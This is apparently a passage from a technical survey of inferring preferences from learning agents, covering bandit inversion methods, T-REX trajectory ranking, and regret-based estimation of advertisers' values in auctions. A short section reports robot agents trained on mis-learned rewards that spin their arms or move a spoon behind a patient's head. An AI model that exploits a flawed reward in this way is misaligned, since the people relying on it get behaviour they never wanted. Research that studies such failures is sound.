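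If the observer knows that the learner uses UCB or successive elimination but not how wide its confidence intervals are, the observer's estimates of the arms' gaps will all be off by the same factor. The observer can still tell that one arm's gap is twice another's. In other algorithms the factor may differ from arm to arm, which would make even the ratios unreliable.

### Many arms with features in common

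A film service offers thousands of films, too many for any user to try each one dozens of times. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes each arm by d known features and assumes, as LOGEL does, that the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. An observer who recovers the weights θ can also predict the rewards of films that the learner never tried.

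The method for separate arms doesn't carry over to linear bandits, where every pull also changes the learner's estimates for other arms. The learner may drop a film it has hardly tried because similar films gave low rewards, so the number of pulls no longer reflects that film's gap.

Guha and colleagues study a learner that uses *phased elimination*. In phase ℓ it spreads its pulls over the remaining arms to measure their rewards accurately, and fits θ to the payoffs from that phase. It then drops every arm whose estimated reward is more than 2 × 2⁻ˡ below the highest estimate. After six phases the cutoff is about 0.03.

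The observer knows this rule and sees which arms remain in each phase. It uses the arms that the learner dropped last, because they survived all the earlier cutoffs and so their rewards must be close to the best. The observer assigns all of these arms the same reward, slightly below the best, picks d of them that point in directions as different as possible, and fits θ by least squares.

The accuracy depends on how different those directions can be. Let ε be the final error in the assigned rewards. Guha and colleagues assume that some of the arms dropped last lie at an angle of at least about ε^(1/ω) from the best arm, where ω depends on the shape of the set of arms. Dividing the reward error by this angle gives an error in θ of about ε^(1 − 1/ω). Since ε shrinks as 1/√T, the error falls as

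T^(−(ω − 1)/(2ω)).

At ω = 1 the error doesn't fall. At ω = 2 it falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it requires a behavior record 16 times as long. For very large ω the rate approaches T^(−1/2), which matches the dependence on T in the lower bound of roughly √(d/T).

If the arms cover a sphere, an arm's gap grows with the square of its angle from the best arm, so ω is 2. In simulations with 4,000 arms on a sphere, the error fell faster than guaranteed, at about T^(−0.43) to T^(−0.49) with six to eight features.

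Guha and colleagues also built a test from film ratings and Amazon reviews of digital music. They used the ratings to compute features for 4,000 items and weights for each user. A simulated recommender then ran six phases of elimination to learn what a user liked. The observer saw only the recommender's choices and had to infer the user's weights. The table gives the length of the error as a fraction of the length of θ, averaged over ten users. The learner's figures are for the recommender's own estimate from its last phase.

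| Features | Films, observer | Films, learner | Music, observer | Music, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.364 | 0.140 | 0.429 | 0.366 |
| 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

With two features, the observer did far worse than the recommender, which had seen the ratings, but with eight features on the music data it did better. This is probably because the recommender's last estimate used only the last phase, when the remaining items were much alike, while the observer picked items that differed. An error of 40 or 50% is still large for either. An observer with such an estimate would know the user's broad tastes but could easily be wrong about a particular film.

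### Recovering the learner's beliefs

Even for a UCB learner, the observer directly infers the gap between the learner's two averages. This is close to the true gap only because the learner has by then tried the bad arm many times. Petriconi and colleagues instead try to recover the learner's current beliefs round by round.

They also consider learners that randomize, as people often do. The best-known example is *Thompson sampling*. The learner's belief about each arm's mean is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In every round, the learner draws one number from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm it knows little about has a wide distribution, so that arm occasionally produces the highest draw. The paper *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that the number of pulls of each suboptimal arm settles near a fixed value here too, but Guo and colleagues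 left estimators for randomized learners to future work.

Thompson sampling has no simple formula that leads from choice probabilities back to beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues therefore work with a family of close relatives, in which the probability of choosing arm a is

q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ)/σ(a)).

Here v is a known function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. An arm becomes more likely if the learner thinks it is better. To go backwards, the observer applies the inverse of v to each probability. With z(a) = v⁻¹(q(a)),

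μ(a) = z(a)σ(a) + κ.

The unknown κ is the same for every arm and cancels when the observer subtracts one belief from another:

believed gap = z(best)σ(best) − z(a)σ(a).

In this formula "best" means the arm that the learner pulled most often over the whole run, since the observer can't know which one is truly best. The observer can calculate the standard deviations, because in this model they depend on how often the learner has tried the arms, the noise in the payoffs and the learner's initial uncertainty, but not on the payoffs it received.

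Suppose the film user has watched 15 thrillers and 3 comedies, and the initial variance and the noise variance are both 1. Then σ = 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.25 for thrillers and 0.5 for comedies. Let v be the cumulative normal distribution. If the user now chooses thrillers with probability 0.8 and comedies with probability 0.2, the values of z are 0.84 and −0.84. The believed gap is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.63.

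The recovery is exact when the observer has exact probabilities and the right v, initial variances and noise. In simulations where the observer's initial variance for one arm was wrong by a factor of two or four, the error was largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered data. The error was worst when the wrong variance was for the best arm, because every gap is measured from that arm.

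### Why the inversion becomes unstable

In practice, the observer never knows the probabilities exactly. If it takes the user's probability of choosing a comedy to be 0.209 instead of 0.2, its estimate of the gap falls from 0.63 to 0.61. If the true probability is instead 0.001, with the same standard deviations, the believed gap is 2.32. The same 0.009 error, which makes the observer take the probability to be 0.01, then lowers its estimate to 1.74.

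This happens because v levels off near 0 and 1, so v⁻¹ is very steep there. A nearly certain learner behaves almost the same whether it believes the gap is 2 or 3. As the learner settles on an arm, its choices carry less information about how much worse it thinks the others are.

Petriconi and colleagues deal with this by inverting only *relevant rounds*, in which the learner chose an arm other than its usual favorite, and that arm and the favorite each had a probability of at least γ, a threshold between 0 and 0.5. Raising γ avoids the steep parts of v⁻¹ but leaves the observer with fewer rounds. The share of rounds that remain, called the *coverage*, also depends on the learner, since one that learns quickly soon stops producing relevant rounds.

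If every estimated probability is within η of the truth, the error in a recovered gap is at most the product of η, the steepest slope of v⁻¹ in the permitted range, and the sum of the two standard deviations. Petriconi and colleagues add up these errors over the relevant rounds and divide by the total number of rounds T. Their bound on the result shrinks toward zero in long runs of a no-regret learner.

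This result is weaker than it may seem because the error is averaged over all rounds, including the irrelevant ones. Suppose 5% of rounds are relevant and the average error in them is 0.2. Divided over all rounds, the error is 0.01. If the run then doubles in length and the learner never leaves its favorite arm, the figure drops to 0.005, although no estimate has improved. The average error within the relevant rounds better measures how well the observer knows the learner's beliefs.

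### Estimating the probabilities from batches

The main experiments use a learner that updates its beliefs only after each batch of choices, so that its policy stays fixed within a batch and the observer can estimate each arm's probability from how often the learner chooses it.

The simulations had four arms with means of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and ran for 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Under the general bound, all the estimated frequencies are within 0.094, 0.064 and 0.043 of their true values for the three batch sizes respectively, with 95% probability. The guarantee for the recovered gaps requires the threshold γ to be more than twice this error, so γ must be above about 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09.

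As predicted, larger batches gave better frequency estimates and reduced the amplification of errors, and a higher γ reduced it further but also reduced coverage. Part of the difference between batch sizes arises because the learner updates less often when batches are larger.

The relevant rounds in this experiment were probably also the easiest. The learner began with the same belief about every arm, so all its believed gaps were zero and it chose uniformly in the first batch. After a batch of 2,000 it had tried each arm about 500 times, and its standard deviation for each was about 0.045. The formula gives the second-best arm a probability of about 2%, well below any usable threshold. Even with batches of 500, the probability is typically about 9%. Most of the relevant rounds must therefore have come from the first batch, where the observer only had to recover a gap of zero.

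People don't usually learn in batches, and a film service can't ask its users to. Petriconi and colleagues also tried a *sliding window*, in which the observer estimates the current probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. This needs only a single stream of actions, but the policy may change within the window, and they offer no guarantee for the method. In simulations, the estimated probabilities generally became more accurate as the learner's behavior stabilized, but by then there were few relevant rounds left in which to use them.

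## Using only the order in which behavior improved

A film service usually doesn't know how its users explore, so it can't rely on formulas for particular bandit algorithms. It may still assume that people get better at choosing films. If a user chose better in June than in January, by their own standards, then they probably like whatever they chose more often in June.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), a method that can use this assumption. T-REX starts from a list of trajectories sorted from worst to best. A person can sort them, but if they come from a learner, the observer can sort them by date.

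### Comparing an early run with a late one

T-REX looks for a reward r(s) that depends only on the state, so the observer doesn't need to see actions. Let R(τ) be the sum of r(s) over the states in a trajectory τ. Under the standard model of human preferences, the probability that trajectory τⱼ is better than τᵢ is

P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

T-REX then adjusts the reward to minimize the loss

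L = −Σ ln P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks higher. When the ranking is by date, τⱼ is always the later trajectory.

Suppose a user watched three thrillers, three comedies and four westerns in January, and six thrillers, three comedies and one western in June. The table applies the formulas to five candidate rewards.

| Reward for thriller, comedy, western | January total | June total | Probability that June is better | Loss |
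|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.047 | 3.049 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 15 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1, 5, 0 | 18 | 21 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The all-zero reward, which is consistent with any expert's behavior, does no better than guessing here, and a reward that favors westerns does much worse. But the user watched three comedies each month, so comparing the months doesn't show how much they like comedies. A reward of 5 for comedies fits as well as 0.5.

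The idea of learning from ranked bad behavior is older than T-REX. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019), which Castro wrote in 2011, sorts demonstrators into ranks and looks for the reward that separates the ranks by the widest margins. An expert's choices don't show how the worse options compare with each other, but an observer can rank those options after also seeing people take them and knowing who did worse. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

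Castro and colleagues applied their method to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, using GPS records from ten drivers in each of three ranks. They ranked drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. The recovered reward was high around the airport, although the best drivers did not go there especially often, and low on mountain roads. The researchers had no true reward to check this against. They also had a direct measure of each driver's success, whereas someone watching a single learner may know only the dates on which it was observed.

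### Training order in place of human rankings

Brown and colleagues tested ranking by date on three of the robots from the LfL tests, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which must run forward as fast as possible. They trained each robot with PPO for 500 steps, saved its policy every five steps and recorded one 1,000-move trajectory from each saved policy. The observer received only the worst 9 to 40 of these trajectories. It trained five neural networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-move segments, so even nine trajectories provided many comparisons.

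A new agent then used PPO to maximize the average of the five networks' rewards, plus a standard penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not make it run. The table gives the distance each agent covered.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, training order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
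| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

With training order, the agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight tests. The exception was Ant with 40 demonstrations, where the agent also fell short with the true ranking, so using training order was not the main problem. The agent did better with training order than with the true ranking in four tests and worse in the other four.

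The researchers used the true reward to pick the worst trajectories, whereas a real observer, who couldn't see the reward, would have had to take the earliest ones. Picking by reward may have made the test harder, since a late run that happened to go badly could enter the set and be ranked best.

Later work has mostly kept the loss but taken the order from other sources. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) copy a demonstrator's policy, replace a growing share of its actions with random ones, and rank the results from least to most noisy. Their method, D-REX, beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that adding noise may not always make a policy worse in more complex tasks. *TROFI* (2025) applies the T-REX loss to ranked trajectories from existing datasets,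 and *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses the order of frames within a single expert video.

A test on language models comes closer to using training order, though it doesn't infer a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training three copies of a base model to imitate the answers another copy had produced during reinforcement learning. All three trained on the same answers, but one used the original order, one the reverse order and one a shuffled order. Their final performance differed.

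### When later is not better

To find out how many wrong comparisons T-REX can tolerate, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbors in the ranking of the nine Hopper demonstrations. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs, or roughly five of 36, were in the wrong order.

Online workers also compared videos of a program playing eight Atari games. Their majority judgment matched the true ranking in 59 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using these judgments, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. On Beam Rider, where the judgments were 63% accurate, it scored 3,457, against 1,332 for the best demonstration. On Enduro, where they were 59% accurate, it scored almost nothing, though it had scored 587 with the true ranking.

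*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found less tolerance for errors. When a simulated user mislabeled just under 3% of the pairs, the learned rewards still predicted new comparisons well, but agents trained on them performed far worse.

Errors from ordering a learner's behavior by date are also likely to cluster. As Ramponi and colleagues note, people make mistakes as they learn and don't improve steadily. A learner who changes technique may get worse for weeks, which puts a whole block of comparisons in the wrong order. The no-regret assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study allows such a dip because it concerns only the long-run average.

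Suppose a typist wants only to type fast and switches from two fingers to ten in the fourth week. Over nine weeks, the typist's speeds are 40, 41, 42, 20, 25, 32, 38, 45 and 52 words a minute. In 12 of the 36 pairs of weeks, the typist is slower in the later week. An observer who stopped watching after seven weeks would see 12 such pairs out of 21, and a reward for typing slowly would fit that order better than a reward for typing fast.

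Watching for all nine weeks does not fully solve the problem. A reward for speed alone correctly orders 24 of the 36 pairs of weeks. Adding a bonus for using ten fingers gets all 36 right, as long as the bonus is worth more than 22 words a minute. The observer would then conclude that the typist cares about technique for its own sake and would give up a lot of speed for it.

### How much better, and why

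Even a perfect ranking doesn't determine the size of the differences between rewards. In the film example, doubling the rewards from 1, 0.5 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0 lowered the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. Once a reward puts every pair in the right order, larger multiples of it always fit better, so the scale of the inferred reward depends on when the observer stops training. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) proves that, for a related method that learns from ordered ratings, every reward that preserves the order minimizes the loss.

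Human judgments can contain some information about how much better one trajectory is than another, because people disagree more about close calls. If 73% of people prefer one trajectory to another, the preference model implies that its total reward is higher by 1. Ranking trajectories by date provides no such information, because the later one is always ranked higher, whether the improvement was large or small.

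More comparisons can narrow down the ratios between rewards if the comparisons differ enough from one another. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. According to the D-REX paper, about seven random comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the possible weights. But a learner's comparisons are far from random. If a user gradually replaces westerns with thrillers and keeps watching the same number of comedies, a hundred comparisons show only that the user prefers thrillers to westerns. The observer learns about comedies only if the user starts watching more or fewer of them.

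Good demonstrations don't always help either. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct datasets in which some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal, yet a ranking method's error stays above a fixed amount. The method minimizes a single total loss over all pairs, so it can do poorly on the comparisons that matter most for finding the best behavior. Their alternative avoids this but requires an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, which someone watching a learner would rarely know.

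### Skills and habits that grow together

A learner usually changes in several ways at once, and the order of its runs doesn't show which changes increased its reward. Tien and colleagues studied this problem using correct rankings. They recorded simulated robots whose actions contained varying amounts of random noise, labeled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward, and trained new agents on the rewards they inferred.

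| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | Success with inferred reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the first task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Arm speed correlated slightly and positively with reward in the data, so the inferred reward increased with speed, and the agent moved far faster than any arm in the recordings. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The inferred reward increased as the spoon moved further in the same direction, even behind the patient's head.

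Removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds greatly improved the result for the reaching arm. Replacing the noisy recordings with runs saved during an agent's training did not help.

Tien and colleagues found that rewards inferred from enough comparisons were roughly right for HalfCheetah, and they attribute this to the robot's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Forward speed also rises as the robot learns, which helps explain why training order was enough to identify the right feature.

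An unrewarded habit that grows with practice would look just like a valued feature. If the film user also starts watching later at night as the year goes on, the order gives T-REX as much evidence for rewarding late hours as for rewarding thrillers. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly with training order, but something similar happened when Brown and colleagues gave T-REX correctly ranked games of Pong. The reward it learned favored long games, even ones that neither side clearly won. A weak player who improves loses points more slowly, so its games get longer.

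Ranking runs by added noise, as D-REX does, would not remove such a habit from the inferred reward. Random actions disrupt the habit along with the skill, so both are most common in the runs that rank highest. D-REX can discard only features that are equally common at every noise level.

The observer needs situations in which following the habit does not earn the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. As a player learns the game, it runs right more often and collects more coins. To find out which the player wants, an observer would have to watch levels where the coin is somewhere else.

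## What can be inferred from a learner known only to have low regret

An observer who ranks runs by date assumes that later behavior is better. A weaker assumption is that the learner has low regret, meaning that in hindsight no single fixed choice would have earned it much more. The learner may explore in any way and may get worse for a while. Researchers first worked out what can be inferred from this assumption in search advertising auctions.

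### Values that fit a bidder's history

For each web search, the search engine sells the ad positions next to the results in a *generalized second-price* (GSP) auction. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. Higher bids win better positions, which attract more clicks, and for each click the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine sees every bid but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser.

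Economists usually infer v by assuming that the bidders have reached an equilibrium, in which each bid is the best reply to the others. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes low regret instead, because advertisers keep adjusting their bids as the market changes.

An advertiser's average profit is v times its clicks per auction, minus its cost per auction. The search engine can rerun past auctions with a fixed bid b′ in place of the advertiser's actual bids. This gives the change ΔP in clicks per auction and the change ΔC in cost. A value v and an average regret ε fit the history if no fixed bid would have raised the average profit by more than ε:

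vΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of such pairs (v, ε) the *rationalizable set*. Each alternative bid rules out the pairs on one side of a straight line. The remaining set is convex, because a weighted average of any two pairs in it also satisfies all the inequalities. For a given regret, the possible values therefore form a single interval, which widens as the regret grows.

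### A small repeated auction

Suppose a search engine auctions one ad position ten times, and each win brings one click. The advertiser bids $2 in the first four auctions, against highest rival bids of $1, $3, $1 and $3. It then bids $4 in the other six, against highest rival bids of $1, $1, $3, $3, $5 and $5. It wins six auctions and pays $10 in total, so its profit is 6v − 10, where v is the dollar value of a click to the advertiser.

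| Fixed bid | Wins | Total cost | Extra profit from this bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | 10 − 6v |
| $2 | 4 | $4 | 6 − 2v |
| $4 | 8 | $16 | 2v − 6 |
| $6 | 10 | $26 | 4v − 16 |

The total regret is the largest number in the last column. It is zero only if v = $3. If the observer allows a total regret of $3, or $0.30 per auction, v can be anything from $1.50 to $4.50.

Now suppose that a click is really worth $4.50. The advertiser started by bidding too low, learned that higher bids are more profitable, and ended up with a regret of $3. An observer who picks the value that gives the least regret infers a value of $3 per click, which is far too low. At that value, bids of $2 and $4 are equally profitable, so the observer attributes the switch from one to the other to indifference.

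The last six auctions alone would have given a better answer. With zero regret, they imply a value between $3 and $5. But regret is a sum over auctions, so their order doesn't affect it. An advertiser that lowered its bid from $4 to $2 against the same rivals would have the same rationalizable set, although its final bid suggests a value below $3.

If the advertiser kept bidding $4 against the same mix of rivals, its average regret would shrink toward zero and the set would narrow to values between $3 and $5, but no further, because every value in that range makes $4 the best bid. More finely spaced rival bids would give a tighter interval.

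### Nine advertising accounts

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing. They chose nine accounts, all from one industry, that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid. For every listing, the researchers picked the value with the smallest regret relative to the best achievable profit.

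Almost 30% of the listings in an account had practically no regret. The relative regret of the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value on average, and a slightly smaller share on listings with more regret. The researchers suggest that the listings with high regret were still in a learning phase.

Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium requires little extra data. If clicks and costs vary smoothly with the bid, the error in the estimated set after N sampled auctions shrinks roughly as (ln N/N)^(1/3), compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. The search engine can use the rules of its own auctions to calculate what other bids would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that an analyst without that information can estimate it if the learner explores enough and the analyst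 knows the exploration probabilities.

Nobody outside the companies knew what the clicks were worth, so the Bing data can't show whether the inferred values were right.

### Bidders whose values the experimenters knew

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) could check the values inferred for players against the true ones, because they had assigned the true values. They used data from 120 people who played advertisers in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, for five ad positions whose chances of a click ranged from 2% to 38%. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player.

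Half of the groups used the GSP rule, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The experimenters told some players their value and left the others to work it out from their earnings.

The players changed their bids more and more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule when they knew their value. But their regret fell, mostly near the beginning. Nisan and Noti therefore left out the first 750 auctions and estimated each player's value as the value that gave the least regret in the remaining auctions.

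Under the VCG rule, estimates that assumed only low regret had a typical error of 23.4% of the true value, the same as averaging a player's bids. Under the GSP rule, their typical error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods based on equilibrium. Only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant. So the weaker assumption did at least as well as the stronger ones, but none of the methods was very accurate.

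The errors were largest for the players with the lowest values. These players should have accepted the worst positions, but they kept overbidding to get better ones. In the second half of the session they still lost more than 50% of the profit they could have made with a fixed bid, while the players with the highest value lost less than 6%. Under the GSP rule, the least-regret estimates for the lowest-value players averaged 137% of the true value.

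The experimenters assigned the values at random, so the players' personalities or abilities can't explain this pattern. Nisan and Noti suggest that the players found losing frustrating and kept trying to win. High regret may therefore mean that a bidder has a low value and dislikes losing. This makes it poor evidence that the bidder is still learning, which is how Nekipelov and colleagues supposed it arose in the Bing listings.

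### Averaging over possible values

The value with the least regret is only one point on a curve, and the shape of the curve carries information too. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume that people are less likely to behave in ways that cause more regret, but don't avoid regret perfectly. They average over all the values under consideration, giving more weight to those with less regret:

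estimate = Σᵥ v exp(−λ·regret(v)) / Σᵥ exp(−λ·regret(v)).

A large λ recovers the least-regret estimate, while setting λ = 0 ignores the behavior. The proposed rule of thumb is to set 1/λ to about 3% of a typical payoff, which is assumed to be the smallest difference people would care about.

One example is a game in which the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. Down gives the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up gives the first player 0 against Right and an unknown amount x against Left. In one group of players, the second player chose Left 68% of the time and the first chose Up 11% of the time.

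If x is 13, the first player's regret is 0.12 per round, the lowest for any whole number. At x = 10 the regret is only slightly higher, at 0.33, but at x = 16 it is 1.47, because the player would have missed a large gain from Up. An error in the player's behavior is therefore much more plausible if x is below 13 than if it is above. With λ = 3, the weighted average of x is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10, while assuming equilibrium gives 13.7.

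Nisan and Noti tested the method on 108 groups playing twelve such games and on all 1,500 auctions of the advertising experiment. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points for the games and in coins for the auctions. Where they tried two equilibrium methods, it gives the error of the better one.

| Data | Equilibrium | Least regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
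| Auctions, VCG rule | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Auctions, GSP rule | 9.73 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

The weighted average did better for a wide range of λ. An exception was games where the two players' payoffs add up to a constant. When the researchers used this fact to pool the evidence from both players, the least-regret method had an error of 1.66, compared with 1.94 for the weighted average.

Part of the improvement in the auctions may come from the choice of candidate values, which ran from 1 to 60 coins. Weighting pulls uncertain estimates toward the middle of that range, 30.5, and the true values averaged 33. Guessing 30.5 for every player would have given an error of 8.8 coins, which is better than both equilibrium methods under the GSP rule and not much worse than least regret. The weighted average's error is far below 8.8, so it does get information from the bids, but its advantage would probably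 be smaller if the range were centered far from the true average.

Leaving out the first half of the auctions, when people learned most, reduced the method's error under the GSP rule from 5.09 to 4.46 coins, so the data from that period mainly added noise for this method.

### Predicting choices when costs change

A search engine that plans to change its auction rules may care more about how an advertiser will respond than about the advertiser's values. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) models this as a bandit in which each arm's cost changes from round to round. The learner and the observer both see the costs before each choice. Only the learner sees the rewards, whose means stay fixed.

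If costs never changed, the observer could predict the arm that the learner has chosen most often. Changing costs make the problem harder, but they also reveal how the arms compare. Suppose a film service varies its prices. If a user picks thrillers when they cost 0.4 more than comedies, but switches to comedies when the difference reaches 0.6, a thriller is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 more to the user. Any single choice could be a mistake, so the observer has to allow for as much error as the learner's regret limit permits.

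The algorithm of Alaei and colleagues tracks every reward function that fits the choices so far. In each round, it predicts the arm that is best under the largest share of them. Each time the learner chooses a different arm, the set of possible rewards shrinks.

The researchers judge the predictions by their regret, because nobody can predict a choice between two equally good arms. If the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the regret of the predicted arms is at most a constant times

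k⁴(f(T) + 1) ln T,

where k is the number of arms. If one arm is always better than the rest by at least δ, dividing by δ also gives a limit on the number of wrong predictions, after adding f(T).

The guarantee is useful only for very long runs. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and a learner's regret of at most 15, the expression is about 11,900 even without the constant. That is more than 1 per round, even though the mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Alaei and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below k/4, even when the learner makes no mistakes, because the costs can repeatedly force a choice between arms that the observer has never seen compared. The gap between k/4 and k⁴ is large, and they leave the best possible bound as an open question.

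### Three ways to measure the error

In the advertising auctions, the profits from all the bids depend on a single unknown number, so the observer learns a lot about it from knowing which bid is best. A film service has a separate unknown for each genre, and its prices may never change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove how much low regret reveals in that case. Their observer predicts the reward function in every round, and they add up its errors over the run in three ways:

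- The *best-response distance* is the reward that someone would lose by choosing the action that looks best under the prediction.
- The *Boltzmann distance* is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the predicted and the true reward.
- The *norm distance* is the largest error in the predicted reward of any action. To make this meaningful, the researchers fix the sum of the rewards, which settles the unknown constant.

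Suppose the true rewards for thrillers, comedies and westerns are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the observer predicts 1, 0 and 0.5. The best-response distance is 0 per round, because the prediction still ranks thrillers first. The Boltzmann distance is 0.06 if β = 1, and the norm distance is 0.5.

An observer succeeds if its average error per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the results in the table, which are the same for one state and for several.

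| Error measure | No-regret learner | Learner approaching a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Possible | Open |
| Boltzmann | Impossible | Open |
| Norm | Impossible | Possible |

### What a no-regret learner can hide

The impossibility proof uses a learner that plays the same action forever. For example, a user might watch only thrillers from the first night and like them best. This user has zero regret whether the rewards for thrillers, comedies and a third genre are 1, 0.5 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0.5. Any prediction the observer makes for comedies is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Because the user's choices never change, observing for longer doesn't help, and the total error grows in proportion to time.

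The proof looks like the old result about experts because this learner has nothing left to learn. A rule that always picks thrillers would also do badly for a user who prefers comedies, so few people would call it a learning algorithm.

But the conclusion also holds for learners that really learn, such as an explore-then-commit learner. In this model an action gives the same reward every time, so that learner can try each genre once, in a fixed order, and then stay with the best. It has low regret whatever the rewards are, and it makes the same choices when the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 as when they are 1, 0 and 0.5.

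The theorem rules out any method of estimating the gaps that works for every no-regret learner. An observer who knows more about the learner, for instance that it uses a UCB algorithm, can still estimate them.

### Copying the last choice

The observer can get a low best-response distance with almost no inference. It can predict a reward of 1 for the learner's most recent action and 0 for all the others. Anyone who acts on this prediction repeats the learner's choices one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most f(T) + 1, where the extra 1 covers the first round, before the observer has seen anything.

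For a learner with a regret of 15, the copier loses at most 16. But it also copies every experiment, so after the film user tries one western, the service would conclude that the user likes only westerns.

At the end of the run, the observer can do better by picking the learner's most frequent choice. With k actions, the learner made that choice in at least T/k rounds. If its suboptimality gap is Δ, it added at least ΔT/k to the regret. Since the regret is at most f(T), Δ is at most kf(T)/T. For three actions, 300 rounds and a regret of 15, the most frequent choice is within 0.15 of the best.

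Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the copying result to several states. Their observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and they claim that the total loss is at most f(T) plus the number of states. They say that the same proof applies, but it works only in environments where a mistake causes a limited loss. Suppose a hiker must choose at the start between two valleys and can't return. The reward at every step is 1 in one valley and 0 in the other. A hiker who picks the right valley has no regret, but the observer has to make its first prediction before seeing that choice. If the prediction is wrong, someone who acts on it loses 1 at every later step, while the claimed limit is only 3, one for each state.

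### Paying the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ask what an observer could gain by intervening, as the helper in the assistive bandit does. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer who can pay the learner for its choices can recover all the differences between rewards, whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

Raising the payment for comedies until the user switches from thrillers can fail to reveal the user's preferences, because a no-regret learner may react late. If earlier payments made it earn more than any fixed choice would have, it can choose badly for a long time and still have low regret.

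In Zhang and colleagues' method, the observer adjusts the payments after every round, lowering them for actions the learner chooses and raising them for the others. The learner seeks the highest total of reward and payment, while the observer tries to keep that total low. The average payments approach values that make all actions equally good. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, they approach 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which bring every total to 1.5. The observer can then infer the gaps of 0.5 between successive rewards from the payments.

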